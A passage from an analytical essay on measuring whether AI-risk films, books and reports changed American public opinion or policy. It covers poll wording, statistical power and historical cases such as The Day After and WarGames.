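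The middle option can matter even more. In early 2026, four polls asked Americans whether AI's effects on society or the country would be positive or negative. The first figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), and the third row comes from YouGov's (2026) poll with *The Economist*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Middle option | Positive | Negative | Middle |
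| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | 17–23 February | Equally positive and negative | 16% | 40% | 31% |
| Annenberg | 17 February – 20 March | Equally positive and negative | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| YouGov with *The Economist* | 6–9 March | Equally positive and negative | 16% | 47% | 27% |
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April | Neither positive nor negative | 31% | 46% | 17% |

The table shows nearly twice as many optimists in the fourth poll as in the third, a few days earlier, almost certainly because the answer options differed and not because the film opened between them on 27 March. Someone who expects both good and bad effects can choose "equally positive and negative" in the first three polls but may have to settle for "somewhat positive" in the fourth. The best evidence for this explanation is a survey by YouGov (2025), which used the fourth poll's wording in August 2025, more than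 seven months before the film opened, and found 32% positive.

Questions about extinction vary just as much.

| Question | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? (Quinnipiac) | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? (YouGov) | March–April 2026 | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
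| How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (reported by Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% likely |

An event that "could potentially threaten" survival is much easier to worry about than one that "will cause the end" of humanity. YouGov also recorded 18% as not sure, while Quinnipiac, which polls by telephone, recorded only about 2% without an answer. Leaving out those who were unsure raises YouGov's figure to 54%, which accounts for nine of the 28 points between the two polls.

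People can mean different things by the same poll answer. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* pointed out that people who say they are "very concerned" about the end of the human race may mean that it is likely or that it would be terrible. Answers can also be inconsistent. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI. Anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology", so the first figure should be at least as high as the second, though chance could explain a gap this small.

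The treatment of unsure people can change the apparent trend in views on the pace of AI. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%, almost the same as Pew's. Among only those who gave an opinion, the share falls from 75% to 65%. Neither comparison is reliable, because the two organisations asked different questions.

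### How large a change a poll can detect

The figures in this part are assumptions unless they come from a named poll. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided and that a pollster questions 1,000 randomly chosen people before an event and another 1,000 afterwards. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest change the two polls can reliably detect is:

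(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 points

If opinion really moved by 3 points, these two polls would detect it only about 27% of the time.

Polls are less precise than simple random samples of the same size because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. This loss of precision is called the design effect. For example, AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of ±3.7 points for 1,165 interviews in July, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have ±2.9. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey, which means its 1,320 interviews were as precise as a simple random sample of about 790. The last column of the table applies the same design effect.

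| National change to detect | People per poll, simple random sample | People per poll, design effect of 1.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 1,100 | 1,800 |
| 3 points | 4,400 | 7,300 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.3 points | 436,000 | 727,000 |

The last row is the realistic one for a successful documentary. If 3% of adults saw a film and it shifted their opinion by 10 points, national opinion would change by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 points. Detecting a change that small would take over 400,000 respondents per poll.

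*The AI Doc* sold only about one cinema ticket for every 2,500 adults, so a 10-point rise among ticket-holders would raise the national figure by 0.004 points. Detecting that would take polls of about 2.5 billion people each, some nine times the number of adults in the United States. National polls taken after the cinema release are therefore no evidence of whether the film changed its viewers' minds.

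Even the effect of *The Day After*, which had up to 100 million viewers in a country of about 234 million, would have been hard to detect in national polls. If the film had shifted opinion among 100 million viewers by 10 points, national opinion would have moved by about 4 points, a change that two polls of 1,000 people would often miss.

Asking respondents whether they saw the film is of limited help when few people have seen it. If 3% of adults had seen it, a poll of 1,000 would include about 30 viewers, and a result based on 30 people has a margin of error of about ±18 points.

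News can reach far more people than a film does. If 40% of adults heard about a report and it moved their opinion by 10 points, national opinion would change by 4 points, which polls of about 2,450 people each could detect. National polls are therefore better suited to detecting the effect of a news event, or of a film together with the publicity that reaches non-viewers, than the effect of a film alone.

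Choosing the question in advance matters here too. An evaluator who checks 20 unrelated questions where opinion hasn't changed has a 64% chance of finding a statistically significant change in at least one.

### The trend before the event

It is hard to find a poll question about AI that has been asked for many years. The AI SHARE database, which Brookings describes, is a good place to look because it collects about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. Our World in Data (2026) lists two repeated YouGov surveys among the few sources on long-term trends in opinion on AI, but YouGov updates them only twice a year, so an event may fall months away from the nearest survey.

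Since April 2023, YouGov has asked people whether they are concerned that AI will end the human race. The figures below come from YouGov's April and November 2023 polls, MarketingProfs for late 2024, YouGov (2025) and the April 2026 survey. The last column shows the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Negative for society |
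| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Whether concern about extinction appears to have risen or fallen depends on the starting date. It rose nine points from December 2024 to April 2026, but was still one point lower than in April 2023.

The last column shows that the share expecting negative effects rose by 12 points between December 2024 and April 2026. The whole rise had happened by June 2025, before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the opening of *The AI Doc*, so comparing only the first and last dates could wrongly suggest that the book or film caused it.

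Extending the trend in a straight line would be no better. Negative expectations rose by almost two points a month up to June 2025, and at that rate they would have reached about 64% by April 2026. The actual figure was 46%, so by this method a book and a film about human extinction would appear to have lowered negative expectations by 18 points. A few small polls are too imprecise to project a trend that far ahead. The graph is useful mainly for showing whether opinion was already moving before the event.

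These polls aren't fully comparable, even with identical wording. The extinction question was the last of three in April 2023 but the 30th in April 2026, after people had rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance and other harms. Those earlier questions may have made people more anxious or made extinction seem remote by comparison. YouGov also uses opt-in panels, which Roser avoids. Panel bias affects estimates of change less than estimates of the level of opinion, because some of it cancels out when the same pollster repeats the same question.

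### Applying the test to seven events

The table lists the main AI media events since 2023 and the best available readings on either side.

| Event | Date | Question | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter calling for a six-month pause | 22 March 2023 | Concerned AI will end the human race (YouGov) | None | 46% (April 2023) |
| One-sentence statement on extinction | 30 May 2023 | Same | 46% (April 2023) | 43% (November 2023) |
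| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 16 September 2025 | Same | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April 2026) |
| *The AI Doc* in cinemas | 27 March 2026 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| *The AI Doc* on Netflix | Mid-September 2026 | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reports of AI-aided cyberattacks | October–November 2026 | AI developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 64% (September 2026) | None yet |
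| Report of staff fears at AI companies | 24 November 2026 | Same | 64% (September 2026) | None yet |

**The 2023 warnings.** The pause letter fails the first check because YouGov's series began after it. This problem is common because pollsters often write questions in response to events. In a second poll that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned even more people than AI did.

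In November, after the extinction statement, concern was three points lower than in April. With a design effect of 1.67, the margin of error for that change is also about three points, so the fall could be due to chance. The statement may have raised concern for a few weeks, with the effect gone by November.

Responses did change in a longer British series, in which YouGov (2023) asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% shortly after the statement. Assuming each poll had about 2,000 respondents, chance could explain only about two points of the ten-point rise since February 2022. AI was also the only cause to rise. But ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement all arrived in those 15 months, so the poll can't separate their effects. Britons were no more likely than before to expect human extinction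 in their lifetime, so the change looks more like a rise in AI's salience than in the perceived chance of disaster.

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows a similar jump in the United States, where the share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since.

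YouGov asked several questions both before and after the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and none of the results changed noticeably. Concern about extinction rose by two points, less than the margin of error of about 5.5 points. The share of people expecting AI to have positive effects on society went from 32% in August 2025 to 31% in April 2026. The share who said AI would reduce the number of jobs was 64% both a week before the release and in April 2026. These figures are good evidence against a lasting national change of ten points, but they can't rule out a change of three, and they provide very little evidence about the people who read the book.

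In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026, about six weeks after *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas. At first glance, the rise looks like an effect of the film.

Gallup's eight-point rise probably began before the film opened, so the film is an unlikely cause. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in a poll that ended on 23 March 2026, four days before the opening. Over the same period, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

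Much of the rise Quinnipiac found could have come from undecided people making up their minds. The share without an opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four, so the rise did not come only from optimists becoming pessimists. Pew, however, found almost no change between 2025 and 2026. This may be because it asks how people feel about the growing use of AI, not whether they expect harm, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on one pollster.

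Annenberg's panel survey, which questioned the same 1,241 people before the film opened and again in the summer, would be a more sensitive test. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7 (an assumption), the survey could detect a change of about 4 points, compared with more than 7 for two separate samples of that size. It still couldn't isolate the film's effect, because so few Americans saw it in a cinema.

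Answers to Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will harm people's daily lives barely changed between March and September. The March poll had about 1,400 people. If the September poll was about the same size and both had a design effect of 1.67, the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three. So the film's cinema run, its first days on Netflix and everything else in those six months did not produce a large net increase in expected harm to daily life. But much of the film is about extinction, which this question did not cover. Quinnipiac has also asked about human survival, but its March list of repeated questions has no version of that question, so the 73% is not evidence of a rise.

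There was also a lot of other news. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, that President Trump had opposed one, and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. It appeared on 16 September, the day after the Center for Humane Technology announced the Netflix release, so respondents must have answered before many people could have watched the film at home.

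The political news may also have affected the parties differently. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. In May, when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, the gap was nine points. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could explain a wider gap, but so could the change of pollster. AP-NORC's July margins of error were 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. With margins like those, the gap would have to change by more than 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if the question were identical. A national average can stay flat while the parties move apart, so an evaluator should look at each party's results as well as the average.

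On 24 November, according to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The same day, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. No pollster appears to have published results from a recurring AI question asked since then. Even a poll taken the next morning could not have separated the effects of the two reports by date.

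AP-NORC's September question could provide a baseline for both. If AP-NORC repeated it now with another 2,140 people, the new poll could reliably detect a change of about six points, for example from 64% to 70%. But the attacks in October, the midterm elections and the trailers for *Artificial* would all fall between the two polls. For the Axios report alone, a closer baseline is YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), which YouGov asked Americans on 5 November.

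A pollster could narrow the window further by asking people which reports they had heard about, then questioning the same people again after *Artificial* opens. The pollster could then compare those who had heard only about the cyberattacks with those who had heard only about the staff fears. This would give each report its own group of people, which a national average can't do, though it wouldn't remove self-selection.

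## Tracing a story's influence on policy

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin believe *The Day After* changed nuclear weapons policy by influencing President Reagan, and they hope *The AI Doc* will have a similar effect on AI policy. Audience surveys can't test whether a film influenced one man, so an evaluator has to work more like a historian, using diaries, drafts and dates.

A story can affect policy by three routes, and each would leave different evidence.

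| Route | Evidence it would leave | What could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A decision-maker sees the story | A diary entry, a question to staff soon afterwards, a change between two drafts | Aides and filmmakers like to retell a good anecdote |
| Viewers press for action | Dated letters and calls that mention the story, and more movement among politicians who received more of them | Campaigners might have sent the same letters anyway |
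| Officials believe the public was moved | Memos about the expected reaction, speeches that cite the audience | Officials may claim public demand for what they already wanted |

The evaluator should ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the story had made no difference. By this test, timing alone is usually weak evidence. *What Are the Odds?* (Becker, 2026) put the Netflix release of *The AI Doc* and a Senate "kill switch" bill in the same headline. But members of Congress introduce thousands of bills every year, many now about AI, so some AI bill was likely to coincide with the release. An early draft of the bill or a staff email about the film would be much better evidence.

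### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is excellent evidence that the film upset him, because he wrote it that day and had no reason to flatter ABC. In the same entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, but he had held both views for years.

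His main arms control proposals also came earlier. In November 1981, he offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. The treaty he signed with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1987 eliminated both countries' missiles of this kind. In March 1983, he announced a plan for missile defences that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

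Policy didn't change straight after the broadcast. The new American missiles began arriving in West Germany that week, as planned. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984, but by then he had also attended a briefing on America's nuclear war plans and heard that a NATO exercise in November had alarmed the Soviets. He wrote in his memoirs that the events described in the briefing resembled those in the film, so the film stayed with him and may have made the briefing more vivid. The treaty came four years later, after a change of leader in Moscow, and there is only weak evidence that the film helped to cause it.

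A popular story cited as evidence of *The Day After*'s influence is false. In the story, Reagan's White House sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting him with a part in the arms talks, but Meyer later said this was a myth.

Reagan's diary is better evidence for the third route. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that his administration would say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". ABC interviewed George Shultz after the broadcast. Officials had therefore changed their publicity to protect the existing policy, acting on a guess about the public's reaction before anyone could measure it. Audience studies later found that viewers' policy preferences had hardly changed.

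### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer from his bedroom and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in his book *Dark Territory* (2016). At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan told the plot to a group that included General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, and asked whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

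The film probably brought forward a policy that specialists already wanted, though nobody can say by how much. The case for its influence is convincing because the film prompted a question that led to an inquiry, which fed into the policy. But officials had worried about the problem for much longer. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about it in 1967, President Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. Kaplan also wrote more than 30 years later, when participants knew how important computer security had become, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts.

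The film also appears in congressional records. A House subcommittee watched a clip at a hearing in September 1983, and a 1984 House committee report on computer crime described the film's hacking as realistic. But the hearing would probably have taken place without the film, because the news media had reported heavily in the summer of 1983 on a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

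*WarGames* had an advantage over *The Day After* because it raised a narrow factual question that a general could answer in a week and the president could act on alone, whereas reducing nuclear arsenals needed Soviet agreement. *The AI Doc* calls for an international deal on AI, which would also need other countries' agreement.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), Tom Cruise's character fights a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. President Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, before signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) quoted Reed as saying that even if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

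The word "more" implies that Biden was already concerned. Two days later, a second Fortune story (2023) quoted the same remark and said that the film had "helped inspire" the order, a claim Reed hadn't made.

The dates also make it less likely that the film prompted the order. The film opened in the United States on 12 July. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Biden had dropped in on a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, and scientists had shown him how AI could model extreme weather. The film might have influenced a detail of the order or how urgently Biden treated it, but no published record shows this.

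### Vance and *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior official reading a story about AI's builders. In a May 2025 podcast interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), Vance says he is worried about AI and adds, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whom Douthat had introduced as the "herald of the apocalypse".

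In February, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance had told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, according to Fortune (2025). In May, when Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He didn't dismiss the idea, but he saw the scenario's race between the United States and China as a reason to keep going, while its writers wanted readers to see the race as the danger.

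Most of the worries Vance listed were not in *AI 2027* either. He talked about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots, the decline of dating and the collapse of cybersecurity. More than a year later, Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported that he was still uneasy about AI that people treat as a person. That consistency suggests his concern came more from his views on family and religion than from the scenario.

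No one can trace any policy to the scenario. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 promised to remove regulations and win the race. A year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the administration as only just coming around to the idea of AI safety. By then it had many other reasons to do so, including what newer AI models could do.

Putting a date in a story can also damage its credibility. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI 2027 scenario, reported that one of its creators had moved the forecast back and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but an official who feels misled by one scenario may not read the next.

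The table grades the evidence for each case. "Strong" means a record from the time, or the person's own account, supports the claim. "Moderate" means the sequence is plausible but other causes also contributed. "Weak" means the order of events is almost the only evidence.

| Story | The decision-maker saw or read it | It changed what he said or asked | It changed policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
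| *The Day After* | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| *WarGames* | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Strong | Weak | Weak, and the dates count against it |
| *AI 2027* | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

These four cases are famous because something happened afterwards. Presidents watch dozens of films that lead to nothing, and nobody writes articles about those. So even the moderate grade for *WarGames* is weak evidence of how often films affect policy.

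### Do stories get legislators' attention?

An experiment can include stories that fail to influence policymakers. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received an email about AI policy containing a story, expert information or only background on the think tank. Some emails stressed technological competition, and others stressed ethics.

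One of the stories in Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The researchers then counted how many offices clicked on a link to a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar.

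Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, in relative terms. If, for example, 10% of the offices that got the background email responded, then 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. Assuming each kind of email went to a third of the offices, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points, so the result doesn't show that stories work better than expert information. The ethical and competitive emails also did equally well.

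The emails went to real offices, and no one there knew that researchers were comparing them, so this is better evidence than a survey of what legislators say they find persuasive. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote. In many offices an aide reads the email, and someone may click because the story seems absurd. Of the five outcomes an evaluator should measure, a click is closest to salience. Schiff and Schiff didn't test whether the stories changed anyone's view of AI or led to a bill.

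The effect may also be smaller now. Both stories and expert information worked better in states with less experience with AI policy. The emails went out in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and few legislators today would find an email about AI novel.

### When a story put legislators off

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, measured what legislators thought after reading a story. They invited 7,387 state and territorial legislators to take a survey in autumn 2019 and analysed 623 responses. Some legislators read a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who can't find affordable childcare when Alisha wants to return to work after their second baby. Others read the same case for state funding without the couple, or a shortened story with the plain argument. A control group read nothing.

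| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Story compared with reading nothing | P value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for the childcare policies | −0.27 | 0.210 |
| Intention to promote them | −0.36 | 0.044 |
| Agreement with arguments for them | −0.30 | 0.063 |
| Agreement with arguments against them | +0.42 | 0.022 |

The fall in support could easily be chance, although the study's title says that stories can undermine support. The evidence is clearer that legislators who read the story were less inclined to discuss or introduce the policies and agreed more with objections, such as that parents should plan and pay for their own children. The story also reduced agreement with arguments for the policies more among Republicans than among Democrats.

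Even these results are fragile. The plausible range for the fall in intention is about −0.7 to almost zero, and the analysis includes only about 8% of the invited legislators. Winett and colleagues also removed people who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, but they couldn't remove equally hurried people from the control group, which had no message to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

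Still, all four results are in the same direction, and in another study that autumn the same story had increased support among the general public. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators already had voting records on childcare, had to think about budgets, and use stories strategically themselves, so they may read them more sceptically. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a film that persuades voters will also persuade legislators.

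The two experiments are compatible, because a story can get an office to open a link and still fail to persuade the person who reads it. Their topics also differed: AI was new to most state legislatures in 2021, while childcare was a familiar issue on which members had already taken sides. The Alisha and Jason result could therefore recur with stories about AI as AI becomes a party issue.

### When a story can still cross party lines

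Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and on the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policy had broad support from both parties, partly because nobody yet knew which party the issue belonged to. Agreement became harder as AI got tied to subjects the parties already fought over, as lobbying became better organised, and as proposals moved from gathering information to stricter rules.

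The evidence has limits. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and the researchers chose laws that had passed, which makes compromise look more common than it was. But their four triggers of partisan conflict are useful for predicting how legislators will respond to a film:

- **The problem.** A story about a child harmed by a chatbot doesn't belong to either party. A story about biased policing quickly will.
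- **The remedy.** Legislators can agree to a study or a disclosure rule more easily than to a new regulator.
- **The messengers.** Academics kept support from both parties, while civil rights groups and technology executives could each put one side off.
- **The policy area.** Supporters of a bill can sometimes choose whether to present it as a matter of, say, insurance or civil rights. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping".

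Recent legislation on chatbots fits the pattern. By mid-March 2026, governors had signed a Republican's bill in Utah and a Democrat's in Washington State, according to a tracker by Gluck and Fryc (2026). On 26 March, a Colorado House committee voted 10 to 3 for a bill to protect children from chatbots, after families testified in its favour (Healthier Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Combatting Harm of AI Chatbots Passes First Committee*, 2026). When the bill later passed a Senate committee, its Senate sponsor cited cases of chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee*).

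These legislators heard stories about victims, not builders. *The AI Doc* opened the day after the House committee's vote, so it can't explain that vote or the laws in Utah and Washington. The votes also don't prove that the families' testimony persuaded members, who may have made up their minds beforehand.

A piece of writing can also bring together politicians who already agree. According to Representative Jake Auchincloss's office (2026), the Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin contacted Auchincloss, a Democrat, after reading his newsletter on raising the age at which children can use social media without special protection. She wanted the same change, and the newsletter seems to have helped her find an ally, which can matter as much to a bill as changing someone's mind.

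### What *The AI Doc* has done so far

There appear to be no reports of an official screening of the film in Congress, the White House or a state legislature. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of THE AI DOC* advertised an opening-night showing at a cinema in Washington, followed by a discussion with campaigners. In May, Siskind and Gormely (2026) told congressional staff in *The One Movie You Have to See* that they needed to watch the film. Siskind and Gormely work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which the Center for Humane Technology lists as an ally of its campaign. These sources show that campaigners wanted officials to see the film, but do not establish that any did.

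Three weeks after the film opened, members of a House subcommittee held a round table on AI at which Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Dave Min's website, doesn't mention the film. Many members were instead worried by Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model could break into the computers of major institutions. Min feared "a revolution" if Congress did nothing before constituents felt the effects of AI. This is close to the third route, but Min was predicting the public's reaction rather than responding to it.

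The influence of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is easier to trace. Representative Brad Sherman's page on *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* cites the title as a summary of the risk and says that co-author Nate Soares advised on the bill. But Sherman had been warning Congress about machines smarter than people since at least 2007, so the book gave him a slogan and an adviser rather than the concern itself. His bill would fund research into how to stop AI from developing goals of its own, which falls far short of the halt the book calls for.

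Other politicians were worried before the book came out. The book's website lists their statements from the summer of 2025 and earlier in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* One refused to vote for "the development of skynet", a reference to the *Terminator* films, but was objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and was concerned about states' rights as much as killer machines. The Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi opened a House hearing in 2025 with a clip from *The Matrix*, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Politicians often use films to explain a view they already hold, so a film's appearance in a hearing is weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

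The campaign attached to *The AI Doc* is called the Human Movement. Its seven principles include that AI companies should owe the public a duty of care and that countries should agree on limits for AI. The Center for Humane Technology lists 17 allied organisations, but it gives no membership figure and names no law or vote that the movement has changed, either alongside that list or in its September announcement of the film's Netflix release.

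The Center for Humane Technology's *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday* comes closest to claiming a result, describing that week's court verdicts against Meta and Google over harm to children as "part of the ongoing human movement". Raskin had testified in one of the trials, so the Center can claim some involvement, but the juries reached their verdicts before the film opened. If the movement includes everything its supporters approve of, its successes aren't evidence of what the film achieved.

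To connect the film to a law by the second route, the campaign would need to keep dated records of which politicians its members contacted, what they asked for, and how those politicians had voted before. It could then compare politicians who heard from many viewers with similar ones who heard from few. This comparison would still be imperfect, because worried districts may produce both more letters and more sympathetic politicians.

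An experiment with legislators could remove that problem, but the numbers are discouraging. Suppose the campaign invited a random half of the roughly 7,400 state legislators to a screening, and that 10% of those not invited would support a particular AI bill anyway. The smallest difference it could reliably detect between the two halves is:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 3,700) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points

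If only 5% of those invited came, the film would have to raise support among them by about 40 points to produce that difference. A more realistic test would offer a short clip by email and count replies or meeting requests, which show more commitment than a click. Many state legislatures start their sessions in January, just as *Artificial* opens widely, so researchers who want to compare offices before and after have only a few weeks to collect the first records.
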